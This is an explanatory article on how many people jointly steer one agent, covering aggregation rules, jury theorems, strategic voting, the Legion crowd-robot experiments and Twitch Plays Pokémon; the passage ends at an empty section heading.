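# Many people steering one agent: crowd control, crowd feedback and voting

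## What it means for many people to control one agent

In collective control, several people, and sometimes many thousands, steer one agent at the same time. The agent can be a robot, a character in a video game, one side in a chess match, a person who has agreed to follow orders, or an AI model. An agent can make only one move at a time and people seldom all want the same one, so every arrangement needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many inputs into a single command, reward or instruction. In 2014, for instance, viewers of the livestream Twitch Plays Pokémon typed button names into a chat, and a program turned them into the moves of one game character.

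Roboticists already had a name for this arrangement, "multiple operator single robot", which Song, Goldberg and Chong (2008) use in *Networked Telerobots*, a handbook chapter on robots that the public can operate over the internet. They argue that a group can catch errors, withstand malicious inputs, pool different kinds of expertise and train newcomers. The usual alternative is to give one person sole control, so any claim that a crowd does well has to be measured against a single operator.

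### Commands, feedback and rules

People can steer an agent in three ways. One is to give it commands, which tell it what to do now, such as "turn left", "press A" or "move the knight". If the crowd gives a wrong command, it can often repair the damage with the next one, but some mistakes can't be undone, such as driving a robot down the stairs.

Feedback is a judgement on what the agent has just done, such as a thumbs-up, a score, or a choice between two answers. It changes how the agent behaves later rather than selecting an action directly, because the agent learns to do more of what people rated well. For chatbots, the main method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, people compare outputs from the model, and developers use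 the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. When the people comparing outputs disagree, training the reward model acts as a rule for aggregating their judgements, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Conitzer and colleagues consider this rule opaque or flawed.

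Rules describe how the agent should act in general. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, people write a list of principles, and an AI model, rather than human raters, judges outputs against them. A crowd can write or vote on such a list, and the rules then apply even to situations that nobody who voted for them had in mind.

The three ways also differ in how well participants can see the effect of their input. Someone who sends a command usually finds out within seconds or minutes whether the agent obeyed, while someone who rates a chatbot's answer may wait months for a new version and can never trace any sentence it writes back to that rating.

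### Turning many inputs into one

Social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, formally defines how many people's votes produce one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns one decision to each possible combination of individual votes. Control by a single operator also fits this definition, as the rule theorists call a dictatorship, in which the decision always equals one fixed person's vote.

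Suppose five people are driving a robot and a post stands straight ahead. Three want to pass it on the left and two on the right.

The crudest rule passes every input through in the order it arrives. The robot might receive left, right, forward, left, right, forward. The turns cancel and it drives into the post, which none of the five wanted. Lasecki, Murray and colleagues described this danger in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* in 2011, when they built Legion, a system that let paid online workers share the controls of a robot or a computer program. They called the pass-through rule "mob". They expected it to work where the agent can tolerate redundant inputs, since most inputs will be what most people want, and to fail at jobs like editing a document, where every extra keystroke does harm.

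A plurality vote collects inputs over a short window and sends only the most popular one. Here "left" wins by three to two. This filters out stray inputs, but Lasecki and colleagues warned that it can still end in a collision. When the crowd is closely split, the winner may flip from one window to the next, so the robot follows parts of two different plans.

With more than two options, a plurality winner can also fall well short of half the votes. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing a restaurant, with 52% for the Chinese one and 48% for the Indian one. Someone then insists on listing the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, which splits its supporters 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins. Votes to turn a robot left can split the same way if it has separate buttons for "left" and "sharp left".

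When the inputs are numbers, the rule can be an average. Suppose the five drivers ask for steering angles of 40, 35 and 30 degrees to the left and 30 and 35 degrees to the right. The mean is 8 degrees to the left, which sends the robot almost straight at the post. The median, the middle value once the requests are in order, is 30 degrees to the left, and the robot gets past. The median is also harder to shift by exaggerating a request. Song and colleagues recommend averaging for directions and voting for distinct choices. Averaging directions still requires care, because the average of two good plans can be a bad plan, as the mean is here.

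Under the last of the main rules, the crowd chooses one member to take control instead of choosing each move. In Legion's version, the worker whose recent inputs best matched everyone else's took direct control, but only while that agreement lasted. If one of the three people turning left is in charge, the robot gets several lefts in a row and clears the post.

How much the choice of rule matters is easy to underestimate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options, A, B and C:

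| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under a plurality vote, B wins with 9 first places, against 8 for A and 6 for C. Instant runoff eliminates C, the option with the fewest first places, and moves its ballots to their next choice, so A beats B by 12 to 11. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. The ballots are the same in all three counts, so we can't say which option the crowd wanted until somebody picks a rule.

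### When a majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument for trusting a crowd is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

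Take *p* = 0.6. With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%. With 101 voters the majority needs at least 51 correct votes:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98

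Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* voters are right. The majority's accuracy climbs with group size because of the law of large numbers. The share of correct votes settles near 60%, and in a large group it rarely falls below 50%. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes it less accurate.

The assumption of independence usually fails, even when people can't talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence each other still share evidence, habits of thought and surroundings, so whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest. People steering a robot, for example, all watch the same camera. Suppose the picture is clear 90% of the time, and each viewer is then right 65% of the time. In the other 10%, the picture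 hides an obstacle and each viewer is right only 15% of the time. Each viewer is still right 60% of the time on average, but a majority vote of 101 viewers is right only about 90% of the time, compared with 98% if their errors were independent. Adding a million viewers would leave it at about 90%, because they would all see the same misleading picture whenever the obstacle was hidden.

Herding, in which people copy what the crowd is already doing, does more damage. In a standard model, each voter copies a single opinion leader with some probability. Suppose the leader is right 60% of the time, and each of 100 other voters copies the leader half the time and otherwise judges independently, also with a 60% chance of being right. When the leader is wrong, only about 30 of the 100 vote correctly, so the majority is wrong too. The crowd of 101 is therefore right about 60% of the time, no better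 than the leader alone. Lasecki and colleagues saw herding in Legion, where they paid workers a bonus for agreeing with the crowd. When early versions displayed the crowd's current choice, workers simply copied it.

The theorem also applies only when there is a correct answer. A maze has an exit and a chess position has better and worse moves, but whether a chatbot should be chatty or terse is closer to a matter of taste. A large majority on that question is useful evidence of what many people like, but not that they are right.

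### Why voters may misreport what they want

Condorcet's argument assumes that people vote according to their real preferences. Strategic voters misreport their preferences to get a result they like better. In the example of 23 voters above, B wins a plurality vote, which is the worst outcome for the four voters who rank C first, A second and B last. If all four vote for A instead, A wins by 12 to 9 and they get their second choice.

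Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, showed that no significant voting system without an element of chance can prevent strategic voting. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the corresponding result for ranked ballots. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, whatever those rankings are. If three or more outcomes are possible, no one person always gets their way, and the rule doesn't use chance, then in some situations a voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

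Relaxing any one of these conditions makes it possible to design a vote in which nobody gains by lying. With only two possible outcomes, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. A dictator has no reason to lie either, and nobody else's ballot matters. If chance is allowed, *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives the example of drawing one ballot from a hat and adopting its first choice. Voting honestly is always best under that scheme, but Gibbard called it unattractive because it ignores every other ballot. Restricting people's preferences can also remove the reason to lie. When the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal, nobody can gain by lying if the group chooses the median ideal.

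The theorem shows that opportunities to cheat exist, not that people will take them. To use one, a voter needs a fair idea of how the others will vote and the ability to work out the best reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters often lack both. Voters in a live crowd may have a fair idea of how the others will vote, since everyone in a public chat can watch the votes come in.

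### Minorities, strategic voters and trolls

Lasecki and colleagues describe a worker who presses only "left" while nearly everyone else presses "up" and "right". This worker may have misunderstood the task, may be malicious, or may be trying to solve the task another way. The record of key presses looks the same in each case, and people who run crowd experiments are often too quick to call all such input trolling.

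An honest minority wants the agent to do well, says truthfully how it should, and loses the vote. This isn't a failure, but it can be frustrating, because people who share one robot can't split up as a group that disagrees about dinner can. A strategic voter also cares about the result but misreports a preference to improve it, which isn't necessarily malicious. In the 2000 US presidential election, supporters of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out were voting strategically, and they did prefer Gore to Bush.

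A troll wants the agent to fail or misbehave. Trolls can be sincere in the theorem's sense, since someone who hopes to see the robot hit the post and votes "forward" is reporting a true preference. A rule that removes every incentive to lie therefore does not stop them. In Condorcet's terms, a troll is a voter who is reliably wrong. If 10 of the 101 voters always choose the wrong option and the other 91 are still right 60% of the time, the majority's success rate drops from 98% to about 81%. With 20 trolls it drops to about 33%, well below the 60% that a single non-troll voter achieves alone.

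Defences against trolls tend to weaken honest minorities too. Giving less weight to people who often disagree with the crowd, as Legion did, reduces the influence of a saboteur, but also of the one worker who has spotted a better path. These calculations also assume that each person votes once. Ballot stuffing, or casting more votes than the rules allow, can give one troll the influence of twenty voters. Conitzer and colleagues point out that protection against it matters for votes over the internet but hardly at all for a faculty meeting where people raise their hands.

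### What to ask of each case

Crowds differ in who may take part. Paid workers have a reason to finish the job, and an organiser can dismiss them. A crowd open to the public includes curious, confused and hostile people, in proportions nobody knows beforehand.

The rule a system uses to combine people's inputs may be explicit, like a vote count on the screen, or it may be implicit in the training of a reward model, where no participant sees it.

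How a crowd can make decisions depends on how quickly the agent must act. Voting takes time because people react at different speeds, and if the voting window is too short, inputs about the same moment are counted in different votes. Lag, the delay between what the agent does and what the people steering it see, makes this worse. A crowd with a day for each chess move has time to debate it, unlike a crowd driving a robot.

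How well a crowd performs also depends on whom it is compared with. A crowd can do better than its average member but worse than its best one. The 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time are right 98% of the time together, which is better than any of them alone but worse than one expert who is right 99% of the time.

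## Paid workers sharing one robot: the Legion experiments

The most direct comparison between a crowd and a single operator comes from Legion, which Lasecki and colleagues built in 2011. They had in mind assistive robots that would do most things by themselves, with people online taking over when a robot met a task it couldn't handle. A user draws a box around part of a computer screen, such as a robot's control page, describes the task in plain language and lists the keys the crowd may press. Legion streams video of the box to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small payments, and merges their key presses and clicks into one stream of input.

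Workers earned 5 cents if the crowd finished the task, plus up to 10 cents depending on how long the task took and how closely they had agreed with the rest of the crowd. Each run started once at least three workers had arrived. In a preliminary test where workers only typed the letter on the screen, the lag averaged 0.85 seconds, including reaction time. A robot controlled through Legion was therefore usually responding to what workers had seen about a second earlier.

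### Five ways to share the controls

Lasecki and colleagues compared five methods. Solo gave one randomly chosen worker sole control, and nobody took over if that worker left. Mob passed on everybody's input as it arrived. Vote held a plurality vote in every one-second window, counting each worker's latest key press.

Active, like solo, put one random worker in control, but switched to another if that worker sent nothing for five windows in a row. Leader also put one worker in control, choosing at the start of every window whoever had agreed most with the crowd so far.

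The researchers added active to find out why leader worked. If the benefit came only from having one person drive at a time, active should do just as well. If it also mattered who was driving, leader should do better.

### Weights that reward agreement

Vote didn't count everyone equally. Each worker had a weight, which Legion updated after every window:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × (total weight of the workers who chose the same action ÷ number of workers voting)

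The discount α is a number below 1 that sets how much the past counts. Suppose five workers each have a weight of 1 and α is 0.8. Four press "up" and one presses "left". The weight of each of the four falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.96, and the dissenter's falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.84. A single disagreement has little effect, but the penalties compound. If the same split lasts five seconds, the weights fall to 0.82 and 0.42, leaving the dissenter with about half the influence of each of the others.

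The formula gives more weight to workers who agree with the others, whether or not they are right, so a worker who alone notices a chair leg in the robot's way loses as much weight as a troll. Agreement is a reasonable proxy for correctness only when the conditions of the jury theorem hold.

Leader used a similar update but compared each worker's whole mix of recent key presses with the crowd's. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two mixes, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If 60% of the crowd's presses are "up", 30% "right" and 10% "left", a worker who presses only "up" scores 0.88 and a worker who presses only "left" scores 0.15.

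### Driving a robot into a tea kettle

The robot was a Rovio, an inexpensive webcam on wheels that drifted badly to the left when told to go straight. Workers had to drive it into a tea kettle a few feet away. They could see the kettle from the start, but objects blocked the direct path. Lasecki and colleagues ran ten trials of each method and stopped any trial that passed ten minutes. For a baseline, they asked three local students to drive the course three times each, as fast as they could. The students averaged 46.3 seconds.

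| Method | Successful trials out of 10 | Average completion time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 4 | 56.0 |
| Mob | 8 | 205.8 |
| Vote | 8 | 232.4 |
| Active | 10 | 165.7 |
| Leader | 10 | 101.7 |

Whether the crowd did better than a single operator depends on who the operator was. An anonymous worker controlling the robot alone usually failed, because workers who didn't reach the kettle quickly tended to disconnect. The four who did reach it were almost as fast as the students and much faster than any crowd. Even the leader method took more than twice as long as the students, though the students were on the spot and may have had less lag.

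Active finished all ten trials without combining anyone's inputs. It gave control to one worker at a time and replaced any who stopped, which suggests that much of the crowd's advantage came from having someone ready to take over. Choosing the worker in control by agreement seemed to save time, since leader was faster than active by a statistically significant margin.

The samples are small, and some of the gaps in the table could easily be luck. Ten successes against eight is weak evidence that leader is more reliable than vote, because if two of 20 trials failed at random, both failures would fall on the same method 47% of the time. Ten successes against four is much stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Vote and mob did not differ significantly in speed.

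The crowds were also small. Between 1 and 14 people voted at some point in each trial, but on average only 3.1 voted in any one second. The experiments therefore tested about three strangers sharing a robot, rather than thousands.

### Why voting broke up plans

With so few people voting at once, the result can change even when nobody has changed their mind. In the earlier example, three of the five drivers approaching a post want to pass it on the left and two on the right. If each driver presses a key in 60% of the one-second windows, they cast an average of three votes per window, close to what Legion recorded. When all votes count equally, "right" wins outright in about 16% of the windows, because enough of the left-turners happen to be silent, and another 29% are ties. The robot is therefore told to turn right about once every six seconds, even though the majority always wants to go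 left, and more often if some of the ties are broken in favor of "right".

Leader and active avoided this by letting one person make several moves in a row. Vote was also slow because it sent at most one action per second, and only at the end of each window.

The robot course suited voting fairly well, because the researchers had laid it out with only one general route to the kettle. Their other task suited it much less. Workers had to copy a table from a photograph of a whiteboard into a Google spreadsheet, and a trial counted as a success only if every label and number was right. Vote failed in all ten trials, while leader and active each succeeded in nine. Leader averaged 78 seconds and active 100, but the difference was not significant. Lasecki and colleagues didn't run solo or mob on the spreadsheet and reported no student baseline, so this part of the experiment compares crowd methods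 only with one another.

Voting failed so badly because a spreadsheet can be filled in any order, and the crowd could press any key or click anywhere. To type "46.3", a majority has to be in the same cell and agree on four keys in four successive seconds. If one worker is ready for the "6" while another is still voting for the "4", their votes cancel out even though they want the same thing. Legion also sorted mouse clicks into squares on a grid without regard to what was underneath, so two people clicking the same cell could count as disagreeing if a grid line ran through it. This split the vote in the same way as listing the restaurant's floors separately.

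Another way to stop people from disrupting each other's plans is to let each person drive alone and combine the results afterwards. In *Crowdsourcing for closed-loop control*, Osentoski, Crick and colleagues had 132 people steer a robot through a maze over the internet, one at a time, and used their 276 runs to train it to navigate by itself. The learning algorithm still had to resolve disagreements between people, but it could do so after the driving was over. This approach only works for tasks people can demonstrate in advance, whereas Legion's crowd could take on a new task immediately.

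Lasecki and colleagues acknowledged that putting one person in charge gives up some of the protection a crowd offers against a bad operator. A troll could go along with the others until elected leader, then control the robot for at least one time window and drive it into furniture. The researchers suggested that where errors have serious consequences, it may be worth accepting more delay for greater reliability.

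### Showing workers what the crowd wanted

Early versions of Legion showed workers the crowd's choice, and copying it was the easiest way to earn a bonus that could be worth twice the basic pay. The bonus was multiplied by the worker's agreement score, and a meter on the screen displayed the current score.

Copying made the agreement score nearly useless, because a high score then mostly showed who copied fastest. Copying resembles strategic voting, although workers did it for the money, not to change where the robot went.

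Lasecki and colleagues stopped displaying the chosen key. Workers then saw only their own last input and whether the robot had last followed them or the crowd. This reduced copying but confused people. Several workers emailed to say that they were following the instructions but the robot wasn't responding to their commands, and the researchers suspected that workers who felt ignored quit sooner.

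Legion's "co-pilot" mode deliberately encouraged workers to copy the computer's owner, who kept the controls and had a weight so high that nobody could outvote them. Workers could raise their scores only by imitating the owner, so the bonus was a way to train them to take over when the owner stepped away.

### Volunteers steering a robot arm and a human actor

Crowds had shared robots before Legion, usually without pay. In *Ouija 2000*, the roboticist and artist Ken Goldberg put an industrial robot arm on the web. Visitors used their computer mice to push a pointer around a Ouija board, each playing live with up to twenty others, according to Digital Art Archive's *Ouija*. A program combined their movements into one movement of the arm. BAMPFA's *Ouija 2000* links the work to the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many independent inputs behave. Such an average varies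 less than a typical single input, so one person's twitch hardly moves the arm. Goldberg and colleagues also studied a shared arm more formally, and groups did better than individuals when the environment was noisy, according to a summary in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues, 2025).

The Tele-Actor, a joint project of Berkeley and the MIT Media Lab, replaced the robot with a person. *The Tele-Reporter* (Tang, 2002) describes a trial in spring 2001 at a lunch for the lab's sponsors. An actor walked around with a camera on her forehead and a screen on her chest showing her current orders. Sponsors at several kiosks watched the video, typed suggestions and voted by moving a coloured square onto the suggestion they liked. *Collaborative teleoperation using networked spatial dynamic voting* (Goldberg, Song and Levandowski, 2003) describes a related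 interface, developed by Goldberg's group in Berkeley, in which participants voted on a sequence of images.

A voting round at the lunch lasted five minutes unless more than half the audience backed one suggestion sooner. Voters usually split among several options, so the round ran the full five minutes while the Tele-Actor stood waiting. Legion's one-second windows, by contrast, were too short for a crowd to stick to a plan.

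Within a few minutes the suggestions had also gone from "Talk to Brian Smith" to "Stand on a chair and bark like a dog". The audience had the actor sing to sponsors and swap people's plates of food. Tang blamed the lack of a goal and the equal weighting of votes, which left nothing to stop a few disruptive users from swaying the group. *Collaborative Tele-directing*, by the interface's designers Donath, Spiegel and colleagues, describes a remedy, a system that took points from users when they posted a suggestion, voted or changed a vote, and gave bonus points to those who backed the winner. The organisers hadn't put it in place for the lunch.

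Points probably wouldn't have prevented the barking. They reward backing the winner, much as Legion's bonus did, so if most of the audience finds barking funny, the points go to the people who vote for it. Users could also see the votes as they came in, which made it easy to copy each other. These users may not have been trolls, though. The actor had no task to fail at, so the silly orders may have accurately reflected what the sponsors wanted to see. Legion's workers, by contrast, had to steer the robot into a kettle and got nothing if it missed.

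### A simulated drone that flew better by vote

The leader rule did not keep its advantage in a later study. In *Real-time Opinion Aggregation Methods for Crowd Robotics*, Salisbury, Stein and Ramchurn (2015) had 480 Mechanical Turk workers fly a simulated drone, with 4 to 13 active in each run. They compared mob and leader with two new voting rules, and ran ten trials of each rule on each of two courses.

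Real-time majority recalculated the winner whenever a new key press arrived, rather than at the end of each window. It counted each worker's latest vote from the past two seconds and weighted workers by past agreement. Real-time Borda, adapted from the Borda count, treated each press as a ranking, so "forward" put moving forward first, staying put second and moving backward last. It ran separate votes on moving and turning and combined the winners, so the drone could do both at once.

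On a figure-of-eight course of 13 rings, Borda took 1.8 seconds less than leader to fly between rings. Majority was slower than Borda but kept about 10 centimetres closer to the ideal path than leader. Mob was more accurate still, because somebody usually corrected a mistake straight away. On the other course, walls appeared in front of the drone without warning. The drone began to steer around them after 1.2 seconds under Borda and 1.6 seconds under mob, while under leader it could not react until whoever was in charge noticed the wall.

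The main problem with leader was that the drone received no command for 12.5 seconds of every minute, since it could act only as often as the person in control pressed a key. Pay may help explain this. Legion's workers could earn a bonus for speed and agreement, whereas Salisbury and colleagues paid people as long as they voted, whether or not their votes helped. Workers also pressed fewer keys under leader, perhaps because most could see that their input had no effect. The new voting rules responded much faster than Legion's vote had, and the ring course gave people little reason to disagree about the route.

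Putting one person in charge helps when the crowd has to stick to one of several plans. Voting helps when the route is obvious and the agent needs constant small corrections, so the two experiments don't really contradict each other.

Nobody flew the drone alone, so there is no single-operator baseline. Leader comes closest, but *Crowd Robotics* (Salisbury, 2018) points out that it can never outperform an individual because it uses the crowd only to pick a driver. Majority and Borda beat leader, which is some evidence that combining inputs can improve on one untrained worker at a time, but little evidence of how a crowd would compare with a trained pilot. Salisbury and colleagues also didn't plant any hostile workers in the crowd. They rejected mob despite its accuracy because one hostile worker pressing keys fast enough could take over the drone, and they left measuring that risk to later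 work.

### Letting the more confident operator decide

Legion gave workers no way to indicate how sure they were, and Lasecki and colleagues listed confidence among the things they hadn't explored. Confidence matters most in a group of two, where a majority vote can't settle disagreements because each one is a tie.

Nguyen and colleagues tested breaking such ties by going with whoever is more confident. They recruited 100 people online and kept data from 80, excluding those who scored below 65% or gave nearly the same confidence rating every time. In each of 100 trials, a participant drove two identical-looking simulated robots through a narrow gap for six seconds each. One robot responded after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. The participant then said which had less lag and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

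The participants worked separately. The researchers later grouped them into 3,160 possible pairs and looked at trials in which both people had faced the same delays but given different answers. The more confident answer was right more often than the better performer's answer, and the less confident answer was right less often than one picked at random from the two.

The rule worked best for pairs of similar skill. It also depended on calibration, meaning whether people were more often right when they felt sure. When both members of a pair were similarly badly calibrated, following the more confident one made the pair less accurate than its better member alone.

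Unlike Legion's weights, this rule lets a lone dissenter win, but trolls could exploit it by claiming to be certain every time. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the same 80 people appear repeatedly in the 3,160 pairs and the significance tests treated the pairs as independent. More importantly, the study shows that two operators' opinions can be better than one when choosing a robot, but it didn't test operators steering a robot together.

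People who operate robots together for a living usually divide the work, which avoids most of the need for an aggregation rule. Nguyen and colleagues note that search-and-rescue robots often have two or more operators each, and that drone crews commonly split the work between a pilot and a camera operator. Recent research still tends to look at such small teams. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) tested eight pairs of operators running several robots. They found that sitting together helped the operators regulate their workload, while a shared display helped each keep track of what the other was doing.

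### When speed matters more than the voting rule

Timing is a recurring problem in these experiments, as with Legion's slow votes and the drone's idle leaders. It is also a problem in games. *Crowdsourcing Controller* (2022) concludes that voting is unsuitable for fast, real-time play because collecting votes takes too long. BongKeun Song's *Speed Over Strategy* (2026) asks whether the aggregation rule matters much compared with how fast the agent moves.

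Song ran 8,010 simulations of a crowd steering an agent along a set path, with trolls making up between 5% and 50% of the participants, and measured how far the agent strayed. According to *Speed Over Strategy*, the agent's speed accounted for 46–97% of the variation in that error, depending on the conditions, and the aggregation rule for only 2–29%. Rules that produced the same effective speed did not differ significantly. Some of the apparent differences between voting rules may therefore be due to the agent's speed.

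Lag explains why speed should matter so much. With Legion's average lag of 0.85 seconds, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 40 centimetres before a correction takes effect. At 5 metres per second it travels more than 4 metres, and no method of counting votes can make up for that. The best speed was about 2 metres per second on a circle and 1 or less on a square, where late inputs make the agent miss the corners.

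At the best speed, raising the share of trolls from 5% to 40% increased the error on the circle by only about 9%. Larger crowds had limited benefit because extra voters do not reduce the delay. With 30% trolls and the agent moving at 5 metres per second, going from 5 participants to 200 cut the error by 28.5% on the circle but by only 2.6% on a zigzag.

The advice to slow the agent down before adjusting the voting rule seems sound for this kind of task. The percentages are less likely to hold in other experiments, because how much of the variation a factor explains depends on how widely the experimenter varies it. A study that compared similar speeds and very different rules could produce the opposite result.

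Simulated participants also do only what their program specifies. Legion's workers quit when the driving got hard, copied one another for a bonus and felt ignored when the robot went the other way. Those reactions depended partly on the aggregation rule. Song's agent also always had one correct route to follow, which left out rival plans. The crowd working on the spreadsheet could start in any cell, and changing the rule there raised the success rate from none in ten to nine in ten.

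## Twitch Plays Pokémon: a public crowd at one controller

Anyone could join Twitch Plays Pokémon, for any reason, whereas Legion's crowds were small, paid and all working on the same job. On February 12, 2014, an anonymous programmer started streaming *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game from 1996, on the video site Twitch. Viewers typed button names into the chat, and a program pressed those buttons in the game. The crowd finished the game on March 1. By then, 1,165,140 people had typed commands and as many as 121,000 had watched at once, according to Twitch's *TPP Victory! The Thundershock Heard Around the World* (2014).

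According to MCV's *When Twitch Played Pokémon*, the programmer only wanted to know whether the format had any appeal. In *An Interview With The Mind Behind Twitch Plays Pokémon* (Hilliard, 2014), the programmer said that so many players could not have been expected to finish the game under the original rules, because parts of it need precise movements. *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (Aleta and Moreno, 2019) gives the fullest analysis, based on the archived chat logs and video of the whole 17-day event.

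### Seven buttons and a half-minute delay

Players of *Pokémon Red* walk a character around a map, catch creatures called Pokémon and use them in battles, until they have won eight medals and a final fight. They need only seven buttons: the four directions, "a" to accept, "b" to cancel and "start" to open a menu. Battles are turn-based, so players can take their time, which makes the game far easier for a slow, clumsy crowd than a driving course would be.

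At first the program sent every command to the game in the order it arrived. This "mob" rule got the robot to the kettle as often as voting did in Legion's controlled trials. But the game could perform only one action at a time, so commands that arrived during an action had no effect. *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch* (Haque, 2019), a student project from 2014, points out that the result was close to a random draw, in which the game was more likely to carry out a command the more often people typed it.

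This resembles Gibbard's scheme of drawing one ballot from a hat, except that people could enter as many commands as they liked. Aleta and Moreno's breakdown of one 15-hour stretch implies that the most active 5% of players, who each sent more than 25 commands, sent over a fifth of the total. The 46% who sent only one or two commands each accounted for about a ninth.

The other complication was lag. So many people joined that the video ran 20 to 30 seconds behind the chat, compared with under a second for Legion. Each action took less than a second, so the character could take twenty or more steps before anyone saw the first.

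*A Crude Analysis of Twitch Plays Pokemon* (Chen, 2014) estimates how many uncoordinated players can share one game before they stop making progress. In its model, every move is good or bad, a bad move cancels a good one, and a good move turns bad if somebody sends another command before the players have seen its result. In one example, players are right 99% of the time, take ten seconds on average to choose a move, and see the result after 0.15 seconds. Nineteen players would then finish about seven times faster than one, because somebody is usually ready with the next move. With more than 46, they would undo each other's work faster than they make progress.

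With a delay of 25 seconds, the same formula predicts that even two experts would make no progress. The real crowd finished the game, so duplicate commands can't usually be that harmful. An extra "right" does nothing if the character is already against a wall, and an extra step across an open field can be undone with one step back. Chen's assumption is closer to the truth where a single extra step causes a large setback.

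### Fifteen hours at a ledge

On the third day the character reached an area full of ledges, which it could jump down but not climb. Part of the route required only the command "right", but a ledge ran beside the path, and a single "down" dropped the character over it. The crowd then had to walk the character back around. The crowd took more than 15 hours to cross the area, which a player who takes the best route can cross in under two minutes.

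A random draw works badly beside a ledge because it gives every minority its share of the moves. If the path beside the ledge is ten steps long and 5% of the commands that get through are "down", the character completes all ten steps about 60% of the time. If 20% are "down", it does so about 11% of the time. A plurality vote would have discarded the "down" commands as long as more people typed "right".

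In the chat logs, "left" is rare when "right" is common, and vice versa. The crowd kept walking right, falling off the ledge and going back left to try again. After nearly seven hours it got past the ledge, but it promptly lost a battle on the other side and had to start over because the game moves a defeated player out of the area. Some of the 15 hours was therefore due to the lost battle rather than bad steering.

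### Why a crowd of perfect players would never get out

Aleta and Moreno modeled the crowd without trolls or careless typing, and these perfect players did worse than the real ones. This suggests that trolls and careless typing don't explain most of the delay.

The model treats the area as a network of tiles. *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2018), an earlier version of the same study, reports 467 tiles. The character can face in four directions on each tile, which makes 1,868 possible states. Moving in a new direction takes one command to turn and another to step.

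In an ordinary Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. To include lag, Aleta and Moreno made the probability of going from state *x*ₘ to *x*ₘ₊₁ depend on *x*ₘ₋ₙ, the state *n* steps earlier, which is the one the players can see. They set the delay at 25 seconds.

They then gave every player the same strategy, which was to send the best command for the position shown on the screen. Suppose the route goes five tiles to the right and then up. The crowd sees the character at the start and sends "right". A few seconds later the character reaches the turn, but the screen still shows it at the start, so the crowd keeps sending "right" and the character walks past the turn. By the time the screen shows the character at the turn and everybody sends "up", the character is somewhere else, perhaps at the bottom of a ledge.

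This crowd also can't get out by luck, because nothing it does is random. The number of possible 25-second paths across 467 tiles is finite, so a character that hasn't reached the exit must eventually repeat one. When it does, the players see the same pictures and send the same commands, so the character keeps repeating that path. In the model, the character fell into such a loop and never got out.

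Real crowds are less uniform, so the next version had three types of users, with 100 users in total at each step. The herd sent the best command for the delayed picture, noisy users pressed buttons at random, and trolls pressed only "down". With one noisy user and no trolls, the character took almost 3,000 hours on average to get out. Adding noisy users cut the time quickly, and it was shortest when they made up around 40% of the crowd. Delays of 20 or 30 seconds gave similar results.

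Random commands help even though most of them are wrong. They move the character to a place it would not otherwise have reached, where the herd's late commands have a different effect, and this breaks the loop. If too many commands are random, the herd no longer has enough influence to bring the character to the exit.

Trolls usually slowed progress in the model. But when there was very little noise, adding a few trolls could speed it up, because a "down" can break a loop as well as any other unexpected command. Aleta and Moreno conclude that people who deviated from the norm, whether trolls, random players or very clever ones, made it possible to finish the ledge. BioMed Central's *What 'Twitch Plays Pokémon' tells us about crowd behavior*, a summary for general readers, also suggests that trolls may have helped.

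The argument that variety helped the crowd is stronger than the argument that trolls did. In the model, trolls help only when almost everybody else is sending the same command, and Aleta and Moreno report no such uniformity in the logs. A crowd with many confused newcomers already has enough noise to break loops, so trolls would mostly have slowed it down.

Lag, rather than the number of players, traps even a unanimous crowd, because the crowd behaves exactly like one player who ignores the delay. A sensible single player would overshoot once or twice, then learn to take a few steps and wait for the picture to catch up. Thousands of people can't easily wait, because somebody always presses something. Kotaku described a plan by some players to open the start menu instead, as a buffer against commands that kept arriving after the character had reached the right spot.

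The players in Aleta and Moreno's model agree because they all respond in the same way to the same outdated picture of the game. Aleta and Moreno call this herding, but no player in the model copies another. The problem is closer to that of the viewers in the first section who shared one misleading camera. Hiding the crowd's choices from the players, as Legion did with its workers, would not have helped.

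### Counting the trolls

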